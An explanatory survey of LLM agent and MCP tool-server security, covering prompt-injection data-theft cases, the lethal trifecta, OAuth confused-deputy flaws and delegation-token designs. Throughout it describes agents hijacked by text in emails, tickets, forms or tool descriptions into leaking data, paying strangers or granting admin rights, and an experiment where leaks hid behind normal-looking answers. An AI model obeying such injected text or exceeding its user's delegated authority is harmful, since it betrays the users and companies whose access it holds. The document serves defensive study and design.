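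Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) describes defenses that reduced the risk without eliminating it. The company had wrapped query results in warnings telling the model not to follow instructions inside them, and had tested this against the attack on weaker models. It had also experimented with classifiers. Other settings limit the agent to one project, switch off groups of tools, or make the connection read-only. A read-only connection would have kept the agent from writing to the ticket, but the agent could still have read the private tables and might have had another tool for sending data elsewhere.

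Supabase recommends read-only mode in its documentation for the server, but the person connecting the server has to turn it on. It advises more firmly against ever connecting an agent to live customer data. It concedes that many people who build software with AI have no separate test database, so they are the least likely to follow this advice. As of September 2025, Supabase knew of no customer who had lost data this way.

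### Copilot Studio

A company can use Microsoft's Copilot Studio to build agents without writing code and connect them to its data. These agents may respond to people outside the company while using access the company gave them.

In April 2026 the security company Capsule disclosed that an outsider without an account could take over an LLM agent by filling in a form. CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026) reports that text in the form could override the agent's instructions and make it send data to a server the attacker controlled.

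Nik Kale, an engineer writing in SC Media's *After the identity fix*, interprets this as a confused deputy problem. Identity checks establish who is making a request and what they may do, but not whether anybody asked for the action. Kale suggests that software outside the model attach a signed record of the user's request to every tool call, so that a tool can refuse a call that doesn't match. This assumes that a user made a request, but an agent that starts work whenever a form arrives may have no request other than the form itself.

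According to Kale, Microsoft's patch closed one route for data to leave but left the underlying problem unfixed. The public record, MITRE's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), doesn't describe the fix, and CISA again listed exploitation as "none". An earlier fix to Copilot Studio seems to have been even narrower. Researchers at Zenity had leaked data from an agent they built in Copilot Studio, and Microsoft responded within two months. According to their account on the Cloud Security Alliance's site, the researchers tested the fix and concluded that it mainly filtered out the particular text they had used.

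### The lethal trifecta

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) describes what these cases have in common. An agent is open to data theft if it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft, because there is then no private data to steal, no way for the attacker's instructions to reach the agent, or no way to send the data out.

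| | Private data | Untrusted content | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Mail, files and chats | An email | An image that the browser loads |
| GitHub | Private repositories | A public issue | A public pull request |
| Supabase | Restricted tables | A support ticket | The same ticket |
| Copilot Studio | Data connected to the agent | A form | The attacker's server |

Willison observes that vendors usually respond by blocking the routes by which data can leave. This is understandable, since an assistant that can't read private data or incoming mail isn't much use, but there are a great many such routes. In *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, Poireault (2026) reports a September 2026 case in which customer records left Salesforce's agents through DNS, the system computers use to look up internet addresses. People who combine tools from several suppliers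 are worse off, because each supplier can block only the routes it controls. Willison advises them to avoid combining private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out.

The trifecta describes data theft, so it doesn't cover agents that do harm by changing something. The stranger's invoice involves untrusted content and a payment tool but requires no data theft. Tenable, a security company, built a travel agent in Copilot Studio and got it to book a free holiday. This resembles the salary case because the customer's messages made the agent use editing rights that the customer lacked. Removing every route for sending data out of the agent would not prevent free bookings.

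Prompt injection is also a poor description of attacks that impersonate the user. Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, an assistant that works inside the browser, requires a click before it runs any of nine built-in tasks, some of which read the user's mail, documents or calendar. Manifold Security found that it didn't check whether a person had made the click, so another browser extension could forge one. The risk was greatest for users who had let the assistant act without asking. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) treats this and three other disclosures from July 2026 as a single flaw. But the forged click ran Anthropic's own tasks, so even a perfect filter for injected text would have found nothing to remove. The assistant lacked a reliable way to identify the source of each request, which Saltzer and Schroeder called for in 1975.

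SearchLeak, another leak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, falls somewhere between the two. It had all three parts of the trifecta, but the attacker's text came inside a link, and Copilot received it as a query from the employee who clicked. The attack closely resembles cross-site request forgery. Labelling outside documents as untrusted would not have helped, because Copilot had no reason to treat this text as an outside document. The security company Varonis found the flaw and reported, in an account the Cloud Security Alliance also published, that an attacker could reach mail, calendar entries and files.

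### An experiment on leaks that users don't see

These accounts all show that a leak was possible, but none gives a rate. *Silent Egress*, by four researchers at eBay, measured the leak rate of an agent under controlled conditions. The researchers ran the agent on their own machines, placed a made-up secret in the text given to the model, and always asked it to summarise a web page, which the agent's software fetched automatically. The page contained instructions to send the secret to a server the researchers controlled. They counted the requests that reached this server rather than judging the agent by its answers.

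The tests varied where the instructions appeared in the page (four places), whether the page was delivered directly or through redirects, and whether the instructions asked for the secret whole or in pieces. Each of the 16 combinations was run 30 times. In 423 of the 480 runs, or 88.1 per cent, at least one request reached the server. In 95 per cent of these successful attacks, the answer the user would see looked normal. In 120 further runs with harmless pages, the agent never contacted the server.

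Sending the secret in pieces made the attack less reliable but harder to spot. Requests arrived in 238 of 240 runs when the page contained instructions to send the whole secret, and in 185 of 240 when the instructions were to send it in pieces. The share of runs in which the first request contained recognisable secret data fell from 96.7 to 26.3 per cent. A filter that checks each request separately for complete secrets would therefore miss many of these leaks.

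The researchers tested several defences on one of the easiest combinations for the attacker, again with 30 runs each. Without a defence, every run produced a request. Telling the model never to follow instructions from web pages reduced the share of runs that did so to 66.7 per cent. Marking the page as untrusted data made no difference on its own, and using both measures together lowered the share to 56.7 per cent. The model still attempted a request in every run when software checked each destination against a list of permitted ones, but the check blocked them all.

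Two of the other results are hard to interpret. Filters that searched outgoing requests for suspicious words or random-looking strings also let nothing through, but the model's attempt rate fell too, to 23.3 per cent with one filter and zero with the other. A filter that acts after the model has written its request shouldn't affect how often the model tries. The paper suggests that the model avoids such strings when monitoring is active, but its description of the filters doesn't explain how the model would know. Something else may have differed between the runs.

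The 88 per cent figure is weak evidence about current products because the experiment used one small model, qwen2.5:7b, with minimal standing instructions and the secret already in view. The researchers argue that stronger models might do worse because they follow instructions more faithfully. In the tests that accompanied the June 2026 audit of agent frameworks, however, flagship models proposed unauthorized actions much less often than cheap ones. The finding about normal-looking answers seems more likely to apply to current products, because an agent can finish the task it was given and make an extra request along the way. It is also consistent with *INFUSE*, where GPT-5 usually completed the user's task while under attack.

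### How often this happens

The people who found the four main cases reported no real victims. The academic case study *EchoLeak* (2025) also records no exploitation of the EchoLeak flaw outside research. Some news coverage implies that there were victims. For example, the headline of Fadilpašić's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (2026) describes ReLeak, which was the work of Cato's researchers, as a "campaign" to steal data from victims.

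The absence of known victims is only weak evidence that attacks are rare. CISA made its two "none" assessments within three days of the records' publication. Microsoft runs both Copilot services, so outsiders can't examine the logs and must rely on its account. If real attacks resemble those in *Silent Egress*, most victims would see a normal answer and have no reason to report an attack.

Two flaws in Copilot also stayed unpatched for months after they were reported, and anyone else who discovered them could have used them in that time. Varonis reported CoSnitch, which leaked data through a crafted link, in December 2025, and Microsoft released the patch on 18 August 2026, according to the United Nations University (UNU). Reprompt, an earlier flaw of the same kind, was reported in August 2025 and patched in January 2026, according to The Next Web.

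The published cases are a selected sample, because researchers choose well-known products and write up the attacks that work. Many of these researchers work for companies that sell protection, and criminals have good reason not to publish. Willison's list of affected products includes 14 from April 2023 to February 2025, from suppliers including OpenAI, Google, Amazon, Slack and Anthropic, which is good evidence that the weakness is widespread. We can't calculate a rate from the list, because nobody knows how many agents read hostile text in that period or how many acted on it. The run of Copilot disclosures in 2026 may mean that Copilot is unusually weak, or that more people were looking at it.

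Severity scores rate how bad a flaw could be, not how often anyone exploits it, so they don't fill the gap. They also vary by scorer. Microsoft gave EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10, while its score in the US National Vulnerability Database was 7.5. Part of the difference is that only Microsoft's score treated the flaw as reaching beyond the vulnerable component's own security authority. Microsoft later gave the Copilot Studio flaw 7.5 and judged that it did not reach beyond its component's authority.

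There is some evidence of attempts outside research. In July, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to steer agents into making cryptocurrency payments. A month later, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) described criminals developing tools for such attacks. Neither report establishes that an agent paid anyone.

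The clearest example of outside instructions in ordinary use comes from Alibaba Cloud. In December 2026 the company said it would stop sending AI agents prompts that sought the agents' operating instructions and data from users' machines, according to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026). It had used the prompts to counter abuse of its service. Whatever its reasons, an agent that complied would have been using its owner's access to answer somebody else's request. Counting the agents that complied would require records of what they sent back.

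## Tool servers that act with their own credentials

A tool server can be a confused deputy even if the model behaves perfectly, because the server may use its own credentials on behalf of a caller who has no right to them.

Grafana, a program that companies use to monitor their computer systems, has an MCP server that lets agents query it. The server logs in to Grafana with a service account, a credential that belongs to the server, not to any one user. *Valid, But Never Issued* (Fogel, 2026) describes how anyone who could reach the server over the network could use this account. The server expected a session identifier, which links the requests in one conversation, but it checked only the identifier's format, so a caller could make one up.

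Grafana Labs responded in August 2026 by adding an optional setting that requires callers to present a token. It considered this an improvement rather than a vulnerability fix, and noted that the server had shipped without authentication. That seems reasonable for a server that one person runs on their own machine, but a company that put the server on a shared network was letting everyone on that network act with its service account's permissions.

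Callers could also choose where the server sent its requests. A July advisory, Grafana Labs' *Grafana MCP server-side request forgery via X-Grafana-URL header* (2026), describes a "confused-deputy flaw" that let an outsider obtain the server's own Grafana token. The fix stopped the server from sending the token to other addresses, but the server still connected to them and returned the replies. A caller could therefore reach internal systems that were otherwise open only to the server. The server's network access was a form of authority that protecting the token did not limit. Grafana Labs also fixed this in August.

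### OAuth tokens and consent

Remote MCP servers can identify their callers with OAuth, a standard that lets a program use someone's account without learning the password. The program, called the client, sends the user's browser to an authorization server, which shows a consent page with the client's name and the scopes it wants, such as permission to read files but not change them. If the user agrees, the authorization server sends a one-time code to the client's return address. The client exchanges the code for an access token, which it attaches to later requests. A token can have an audience, meaning the service that should accept it. Anyone who holds an ordinary token can use it, so it matters where the code and the token are sent. In MCP, the client is part of the agent's software, and the tool server is the service that accepts the token.

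### Consent for one client, used by another

Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes a confused deputy attack on proxy servers that connect agents to another company's service. Suppose the office manager's agent reaches an online document store through such a proxy. The proxy uses one fixed client identity with the store for every agent, but each agent's client can register automatically with the proxy and get its own identity there. When the manager first connects, the store requests consent and sets a cookie in the manager's browser recording that the manager approved the proxy.

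An attacker registers another client with the proxy, gives a return address they control, and sends the manager a link that starts a new authorization. The document store finds the cookie and skips its consent page. The proxy sends a code to the attacker's address, and the attacker exchanges it for a token that works at the proxy. The attacker can then use the document store as the manager, who never approved the attacker's client.

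The document store correctly treated the proxy as approved by the manager, but it could not detect that a different client was now making the request, because the proxy presented the same identity both times. Tymshare's operating system had a similar problem when it received a file name with no record of who had supplied it. The cookie also stores the result of an earlier check, which is the kind of shortcut that Saltzer and Schroeder distrusted.

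The fix belongs in the proxy, since only the proxy can tell the clients apart. Before it sends a user to the document store, it must check whether the user has approved this particular client. If not, it must show its own consent page with the client's name, the scopes and the return address. It must not set the cookie that tracks this authorization until the user agrees, because otherwise an attacker can bypass the consent page.

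The protocol now discourages automatic registration, although older servers may still support it. Under the preferred method, a client's identity is a web address where its developer publishes a description of it. This proves who controls the address but not which program on the user's computer is waiting for the code, so a malicious program there can still impersonate a well-known client.

### Tokens for the wrong server

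If a server doesn't check a token's audience, which is the service the token was issued for, it will also accept valid tokens that the same authorization server issued for other services. For example, suppose a calendar server and the payment server accept tokens from the same authorization server. A dishonest operator of the calendar server could take the token that the manager's agent sends and present it to the payment server.

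Token passthrough, where the tool server accepts the client's token and forwards it unchanged to the service behind it, makes this worse. The service may rely on the tool server to have checked the token, and may log the request under the wrong program. A client that holds such a token can also send it directly to the service, bypassing any limits the tool server imposes.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids a tool server from passing a client's token on to another service. A client must name the intended server when it requests a token, and a server must reject any token that wasn't issued for it. To call another service, the tool server needs a separate token from that service's authorization server. It then uses each credential for its own purpose, much as Hardy wanted the compiler to do. Clients must name the intended server even when the authorization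 server ignores the name, so the scheme depends partly on the authorization server.

### What the specification requires

The current revision of the specification is dated 28 July 2026. Its main safeguards have different status:

| Safeguard | Status |
|---|---|
| Using the authorization rules at all | Optional, but recommended for servers reached over the web |
| Naming the intended server when requesting a token | Required of clients |
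| Rejecting tokens issued for another server | Required of servers |
| Never forwarding the client's token | Required of servers |
| Asking for consent to each automatically registered client | Required of proxies with one fixed identity |
| Short-lived access tokens | Recommended |
| Requesting only the scopes an operation needs | Recommended |
| Extra warnings when the return address is on the user's own computer | Recommended |

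The first row weakens the others because the token requirements apply only to implementations that support authorization, as Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) explains. Servers that run as local programs on the user's computer should instead take their credentials from their environment. Stack Overflow's *Is that allowed?* (2026) says this often means an API key in a configuration setting, and that the specification doesn't cover how a server logs in to the services behind it. A server can therefore follow every rule about incoming tokens and still use one powerful account for all its users.

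The recommendation on scopes makes an exception when a server doesn't say which scopes a request needs: the client should then ask for every scope the server lists. The reasoning is that a general-purpose agent can't judge which scopes matter, so the user should decide on the consent page. A developer whose server lists every scope will therefore receive tokens that permit everything, unless users read that page carefully.

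The July revision also removed sessions from the protocol (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026). A server that needs to keep data between calls, such as the contents of a shopping cart, now issues a handle, which the client sends back as an ordinary tool argument. Under the security guidance, servers must not treat possession of a handle as proof of identity and should tie each handle to a user. A server that accepts a handle without checking which user sent it could have the same flaw as Grafana's server, with handles in place of session identifiers.

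### How deployed servers handle authorization

Many servers don't identify their callers. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found 7,973 live servers through search engines that index machines on the internet. Of these, 40.55 per cent offered their tools without authentication, 29 per cent used fixed keys or tokens, and 30.45 per cent used OAuth. Most of the open servers sampled were tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data, but one let anybody query more than 5,000 internal records, including customers' names and addresses.

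Zhou and colleagues then tested 119 of the OAuth servers closely and found at least one flaw in each. At 114 of them, an anonymous client could register any return address. At 72, the consent page didn't show the user the return address. The proxy attack relies on weaknesses like these, and 81 of the servers passed users on to another service. However, the study didn't count how many servers the whole attack would work on.

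The 100 per cent failure rate partly reflects how the researchers chose the servers. They tested only servers with automatic registration, where the most common flaw occurs. They also had to exclude 316 servers because strict company access controls prevented testing, and those servers may well be more carefully secured.

*Exposed by Design*, an August 2026 audit, found that 380 of 414 internet-facing servers (91.8 per cent) lacked OAuth, compared with about 70 per cent in Zhou and colleagues' sample. The samples differ, so this isn't evidence that OAuth use declined between the studies, and a server without OAuth may still require a key. A more worrying finding is that the 640 servers in the audit's larger pool advertised 687 tools for running operating system commands with no authentication.

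Some servers authenticate themselves to a service but never check who is calling them. Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*, analysed the source code of 6,137 servers and judged that 2,846 (46.4 per cent) either lacked authorization or carried it over from one caller to the next. Their examples include servers for Slack and Amazon's cloud services that log in once with a powerful credential and use it for every call.

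The true share could be higher, because the paper lists only 2,554 servers as secure and leaves 737 in neither group. Excluding those 737, the insecure share is 53 per cent. But source code doesn't show who can reach a server. If a server runs on one person's computer and answers only that person's agent, the missing check may do no harm.

### The right client with the wrong request

Even if every server followed all of these rules, the payment server would still pay the stranger's invoice, because the request comes from the office manager's own client with a token issued for that server. Requiring consent for each client keeps out the wrong client, and checking the audience stops a token from working at the wrong server, but neither verifies that the manager wanted this payment. The attack on GitHub's server didn't need a stolen or misdirected token either.

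A tool server that uses one account for everyone must check what each caller is allowed to do, as well as who they are. For example, a company might require a token from each employee who calls its Grafana tool server, but still have the server access Grafana through a shared service account. An employee could then read dashboards that their own Grafana account can't open. Alternatively, the server could log in to Grafana with each caller's own credential.

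Narrowing scopes helps only as much as limiting which tools are exposed, because a scope usually covers a whole kind of operation. The consent page lists scopes, not the account number in a particular call. Scopes also tend to accumulate, because when a server refuses a call for lack of a scope, the specification recommends that the client request the missing scope along with those it requested before. An injected instruction could prompt such a request, and the user would see only that the agent needed another permission.

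To address unintended requests, the previous revision of the Model Context Protocol (2025) recommended that agent software show users a tool's inputs before calling the server and ask them to confirm sensitive operations. These steps were optional, and they rely on the user to notice errors such as a wrong account number.

### Several servers in one context

When an agent connects to several servers, its software typically puts all of their tool descriptions into the model's context. Each description can then affect how the model uses any of the tools.

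In tool poisoning, an attacker hides instructions for the model in a tool's description. This is called shadowing when a description from one server changes how the model uses another server's tool. Suppose the office manager adds a currency converter to the agent. The converter's description could contain an instruction to change the account number whenever the model makes a payment, and the model might follow it without calling the converter. The payment server would still receive a valid token from the right client, and the converter's operator would need no access to that server.

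The Model Context Protocol recommends unique tool names only within each server, so two servers may offer tools with the same name, which can cause confusion. A server can also change a tool's description after the user has approved it.

Servers can label a tool as read-only or destructive, and agent software can use the labels to decide when to ask for confirmation. A March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol blog explains that the software must not trust these labels unless it trusts the server, because a server can label a tool read-only and delete files anyway. Even accurate labels wouldn't be enough, because a tool that searches mail may be harmless in one session and dangerous in another, depending on what else the agent can do. In the post's example, researchers combined a calendar server with a tool that runs code on the user's machine, and an outsider's calendar event was enough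 to make data theft possible.

### Chains of legitimate tools

*Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) tried to measure how many public tools could contribute to an attack of this kind. None of the servers in its scenario is malicious. Separate tools supply the three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta: one brings in an outsider's text, another reads private data, and a third sends the data out.

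The researchers' system, MCP-SEC, gathered 1,360 servers from two online directories and an open-source list. It included only servers packaged so that users can run them without installing other software by hand. MCP-SEC connected to each server and requested its list of tools, which yielded 12,230 tools in total. A language model read the descriptions and judged whether each tool could perform one of the three steps, and three people reviewed its answers and settled disagreements by majority vote. This process flagged 5,666 tools.

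MCP-SEC next tried out the flagged tools in a real agent application. It sent the agent requests that named the tool to use and, where possible, planted fake secrets to see whether the tool read them or sent them out. People again reviewed the results. The tests confirmed 1,062 tools, or 8.7 per cent of the total, on 370 servers:

| What the tool can do | Confirmed tools |
|---|---|
| Bring in text from outside | 487 |
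| Read private data | 406 |
| Send data out | 190 |

These figures add up to more than 1,062 because 19 tools could perform more than one step, and two of those could perform all three.

The other 4,604 flagged tools aren't necessarily harmless. Some tools rely on outside services or other resources that the researchers didn't control, and may have failed the test for that reason. Because each request named the tool openly, the test established that a confirmed tool works as described, but not that a model would obey a stranger's instruction to call it. Under this scheme, a tool that fetches web pages counts as a possible first step in an attack, even though people install it to fetch web pages.

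Removing the confirmed tools from the directories would make little sense. Choosing one tool from each row of the table gives about 37.6 million possible chains, most of which no user will ever install. Someone who vets servers one at a time can't tell which chains a particular user will end up with. The agent's software has the full list of connected tools, but the payment server doesn't, no matter how carefully it checks its tokens.

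## Passing authority from one agent to another

A tool server has even less information about the user's purpose when the agent calling it isn't the one the user spoke to. Developers often divide a job between a lead agent, which plans the work, and sub-agents that specialise in searching, checking or paying. The limits the user set can get lost at each handover.

### Who delegated, and where the text came from

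Surapani and colleagues arrange the principals in five layers. The user is at the top, and every later action should stay within what the user delegated. The second layer is the operator, the company that runs the agent, chooses its tools and supplies its credentials. The operator may forbid things the user wants. The lower layers are, in order, the lead agent, the sub-agents, and the tools and the services behind them. Real systems don't always form a straight line, since agents can delegate to their peers, split a task between several sub-agents, or combine the results.

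For any request sent down this chain, Surapani and colleagues ask separately who passed authority to whom and where the content came from. Both questions apply to a mailbox, because an agent needs authority to read it and its messages may contain a stranger's instructions.

Suppose a lead agent working for an office manager tells a finance sub-agent to pay an invoice, but both the request to pay and the account number came from a stranger's email. A system that records only the delegation will treat the stranger's request as the manager's.

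### An invoice summary that ends in a payment

Surapani and colleagues work through an example in which the user never asked for a payment:

1. A user authorises a lead agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, which requires only permission to read.
2. The lead agent reads a message containing untrusted text.
3. The text asks for a payment.
4. The lead agent passes the request to a finance sub-agent but doesn't pass on the read-only limit.
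5. The payment tool receives a valid credential and makes the payment.
6. The payment service knows who called it, but not that a stranger's text led the lead agent to exceed what the user had delegated.

The read-only limit disappeared at the fourth step. Until then it existed only in the wording of the user's request, and agents tend to shorten or rephrase a task when they pass it on. The finance sub-agent never received the limit, so even a model that resists injected text would have had little basis for refusing.

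The payment service can't catch the error, just as it couldn't reject the stranger's invoice. It would receive the same credential, account number and amount if the user had wanted this payment.

Either the request has to carry the user's limit, or some component that knows the limit has to check the request before it reaches the service. Surapani and colleagues use the term "authorization envelope" for a limit that software can check. It sets out the permitted operations, objects and recipients, a time window, and the number of further handovers allowed. People don't write their requests this way. Someone who asks an agent to "summarize and send the report" hasn't said who may receive it, and a model that fills in the gap may grant more than the user intended.

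### ServiceNow's agents

ServiceNow's software helps companies handle IT requests and other internal work. Its Now Assist agents can find and recruit one another when they can't finish a task alone. In 2025 Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni showed how someone outside a conversation could exploit this.

Costello set up two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents so that only an administrator could use them. One read and summarised support tickets, and the other could read, create and change records. Costello also created a low-privilege user who could file tickets but not read other people's. When the administrator ran the summarising agent on this user's ticket, text in the ticket led it to recruit the second agent, which copied a confidential ticket's description into the user's ticket, where the user could read it. In other tests, the agents gave a user the administrator role or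 emailed the contents of records outside the company.

The attack used the administrator's authority. By default, Now Assist agents run with the rights of whoever started the conversation, so ServiceNow's access rules allowed the agent to read any confidential ticket the administrator could read, including the one in the attack. Nothing checked whether the author of a ticket should be able to direct that access. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout the tests.

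Picking an agent with a modest job did not protect the administrator, because that agent could recruit a more powerful one and the administrator's full rights went with the request. Tymshare's compiler also received all the rights of the person who ran it, but here the administrator may not have known that the second agent was involved. ServiceNow puts agents that share a channel on the same team by default and makes them discoverable to each other.

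ServiceNow told Costello that this behaviour was intended, and it updated its documentation. Costello agreed that the configuration was the cause, and told The Hacker News (2025) that the behaviour "isn't a bug in the AI". AppOmni advises companies to require a person to review each action by a powerful tool, and to put agents with different jobs on separate teams. AppOmni sells a product that monitors these agents. Its report describes tests, not an attack on a customer.

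Narrower delegation would have stopped the copying. If the administrator's request had carried only the right to read and categorise one ticket, the second agent couldn't have opened the confidential one, whatever instructions the text contained.

### Exchanging one token for another

Agents from different companies can also pass work to each other. Google introduced the Agent2Agent protocol for this in April 2025. Each agent publishes a card describing what it can do. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani et al., 2026) notes that the protocol relies on OAuth for access. OAuth has had a standard way to pass authority along a chain since *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, 2020). A program that holds a token presents it to the authorization server and receives a new one for the next service.

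The new token can represent either impersonation or delegation. With impersonation, it names only the user, so the next service can't tell the agent from the user. With delegation, it names the user as the subject and the agent as the current actor. Each further exchange adds the new actor as the outermost entry and nests the earlier one inside it. In the invoice example, the payment service might receive a token that lists the finance sub-agent as currently acting for the user and the lead agent as the previous actor.

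This record would help an investigator, but the standard lets the payment service use only part of it to decide on access. The service may consider the token's main contents and the current actor, but earlier actors are "informational only". So the service can't refuse a payment on the grounds that the request passed through an agent that reads strangers' mail.

Token exchange can also narrow authority, because the authorization server may issue a new token with fewer scopes than the old one. The standard leaves that decision to whoever runs the server. Every handover requires a call to the server, which may be slow or impossible if the agents work across several companies.

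The record can be wrong even as a history of the delegation. *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)*, a note sent to the OAuth working group in February 2026, points out that nobody signs the individual entries. The authorization server signs the token as a whole, and the standard doesn't require it to check that the tokens it combines belong to the same task. A compromised agent that works on several tasks could therefore obtain a correctly signed token describing a delegation that never happened.

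The note analyses the text of the standard and reports no test on a running system. Defenders of the standard can reply that services following it already shouldn't rely on earlier actors for access decisions. This is a fair reply about access, but it doesn't help an auditor who uses the record to work out who was responsible.

*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes that each agent sign its own step, with every signature tied to the steps before it. This is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards. Another draft, *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (2026), counts several dozen drafts on agent identity or delegation and says that in June 2026 the OAuth working group took on the topic of agents acting for users.

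### Tokens that a holder can only narrow

Birgisson, Politz and colleagues designed macaroons for cloud services in *Macaroons* (2014), years before LLM agents existed. A macaroon is a token to which any holder can add restrictions without contacting the service that issued it. Recipients of the restricted token cannot remove those restrictions.

This works through HMAC, a function that computes a short code from a key and a message. Anyone with the key can compute the code, but nobody can feasibly work back from the code to the key. In an example from the paper, a storage service keeps a secret key *K* and issues a macaroon with a random identifier *n*. Each new restriction uses the previous code as its key:

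| Restrictions so far | Code attached to the macaroon | What the holder may do |
|---|---|---|
| None | *s*₀ = HMAC(*K*, *n*) | Read and change every block of data |
| Blocks 100 to 500 | *s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, "blocks 100 to 500") | Read and change those blocks |
| Blocks 100 to 500, read only | *s*₂ = HMAC(*s*₁, "read only") | Read those blocks |

A lead agent holding the second macaroon can compute *s*₂ and give a sub-agent the third. The sub-agent receives the identifier, both restrictions and *s*₂, but not *s*₁. It can't remove "read only" without *s*₁, which it can't recover from *s*₂. The storage service can recompute the whole sequence from *K*. If the final code matches *s*₂, the service checks the request against every restriction and refuses a write.

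A restriction in a macaroon can also require fresh proof from another service, such as confirmation that a fraud check has approved the request. The macaroon's validity would then depend on something the agent's own software doesn't control.

If the user in the invoice example had given the lead agent a macaroon for reading the inbox, no token derived from it could have authorised a payment. But this helps only if the finance sub-agent has to use the token it receives. If the operator has also given the sub-agent its own payment credential, the sub-agent can ignore the macaroon and pay with that credential, just as Hardy's compiler opened the billing file with its own license. An operator therefore gains very little from adding narrowing tokens if it leaves the old credentials in place. *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) likewise requires the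 agent to act under the received token, not under ambient authority.

Another drawback of macaroons is that checking one requires the secret key, and anyone with that key can also create macaroons. A company may not want to share it with every tool server. Niyikiza's draft uses public-key signatures instead, so a tool server can check the chain without being able to issue new authority. Its tokens name the tools an agent may call and limit the arguments. Each token is also tied to a particular key, so a thief needs more than a copy of the token to use it.

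A server that checks such a chain needs an exact rule for what counts as narrower. *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains* (Asor, 2026) proposes a rule under which the server accepts a new token only if the previous token covers every operation the new one permits, and the new one repeats every earlier limit at least as strictly. The new token also must not last longer than the previous one or allow a longer chain. Suppose the lead agent may pay up to £5,000 and gives the finance sub-agent a token that doesn't mention a maximum. The server rejects that token, because leaving out the maximum would remove the limit. The lead agent still has its own broader token, so narrowing protects against misuse by the sub-agent but not by the lead agent.

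The harder problem is who chooses the restrictions. Asor writes that injected text can't lead a sub-agent to use authority that the agent above it lacked. This protects the summary task, where no agent in the chain had authority to pay. But suppose the office manager asks for this month's invoices to be paid. The lead agent now has authority over payments, and after reading the stranger's email it can issue a token for one payment to the stranger's account. This token is narrower than the lead agent's own, so every check on the chain succeeds. To prevent this, someone has to restrict the accounts before the lead agent reads the mail, which raises the same difficulty that ScopeGate has with suppliers nobody has paid before.

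### How much the existing standards cover

Dantuluri and Sundi tested agent frameworks and found no built-in authorization in three of them. They also compared nine standards and token designs with eight requirements for safe delegation. Four of the requirements show how the designs complement each other. SPIFFE, in the third row, gives each running program an identity that it can prove to others.

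| | Traces authority back to the original grant | Narrows authority at each handover | Ties the token to its holder | Keeps tokens short-lived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token exchange | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
| Macaroons | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| SPIFFE | Partly | No | Yes | Yes |
| MCP's authorization rules | Partly | No | Partly | Yes |

No design met all eight requirements. Dantuluri and Sundi based the ratings on their own reading of the specifications and invite others to check them. Some ratings do need checking, since two of the paper's tables are inconsistent on whether MCP's rules provide key rotation, revocation and audit records. The "yes" for macaroons in the first column also needs qualifying, because a macaroon proves that its authority descends from the original one but not which agents held it along the way.

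Dantuluri and Sundi then built a broker that combines these features. It issues a narrower token at each handover, ties the token to the receiving agent, and checks every tool call without consulting a model. They simulated a company with 8,100 possible actions and generated 2,000 random delegations. A compromised sub-agent could perform an average of 1.5 actions with the broker, compared with all 8,100 when the agents shared one broad credential.

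The size of that drop is not very informative, because Dantuluri and Sundi chose both the number of actions and the size of the tasks. The more useful result is that a sub-agent's reach depended on its task and didn't grow with the size of the company. The broker rejected all 200,000 forged tokens and took about 2.6 microseconds per decision, so speed is a poor reason to leave out such a check. As Dantuluri and Sundi had expected, a stolen token worked when the attacker could also present the victim's identity.

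The broker was not tested with a live model, and its code has not been released. A reach of 1.5 actions is enough for an attacker if one of those actions is a payment. The broker keeps a hijacked agent within its task, but can't detect whether the agent is still doing that task for the user.

### An attacker with the signing key

In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an attacker takes over an agent and the key it uses to sign approvals. They built four agents in LangGraph. A Supervisor, ordinary code with no model, sent each task through the other three in a fixed order. A Researcher gathered information, a Validator approved or rejected the task, and an Executor carried it out on a database of 1,000 email records. Of the 60 tasks, 36 were safe and 24 were unsafe.

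Requests to the Executor had to pass two checks. The first required a signed, single-use token valid for one task. The second was a policy check that determined whether the action was permitted, independently of the Validator's decision.

In the main attack, the researchers replaced the Validator with a routine that forged approvals. It had the signing secret, so it could produce a valid token for each one. They ran the 60 tasks once under each of four conditions:

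| Checks in force | Unsafe tasks carried out |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Signed token only | 100% |
| Policy check only | 0% |
| Both | 0% |

The signed token's failure follows almost directly from the set-up, since anyone with the secret can sign anything. As Safin and colleagues put it, "a signature authorizes provenance, not permission". The experiment is still a useful warning about designs in which the agent that approves an action also holds the key, but it gives no reason to abandon signatures. A signed token should prevent forgery and reuse by an attacker without the secret, though the researchers didn't test that case.

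The policy check's perfect score also calls for caution. The first version of the policy copied the researchers' safe and unsafe labels for the tasks, so it could hardly fail. The researchers then wrote a separate list of permitted actions and the data each could access, without using the labels, and again no unsafe task got through. However, the same group wrote both the list and the tasks, and the list matched the labels on all 60 tasks. A real company's policy will have gaps that this one didn't.

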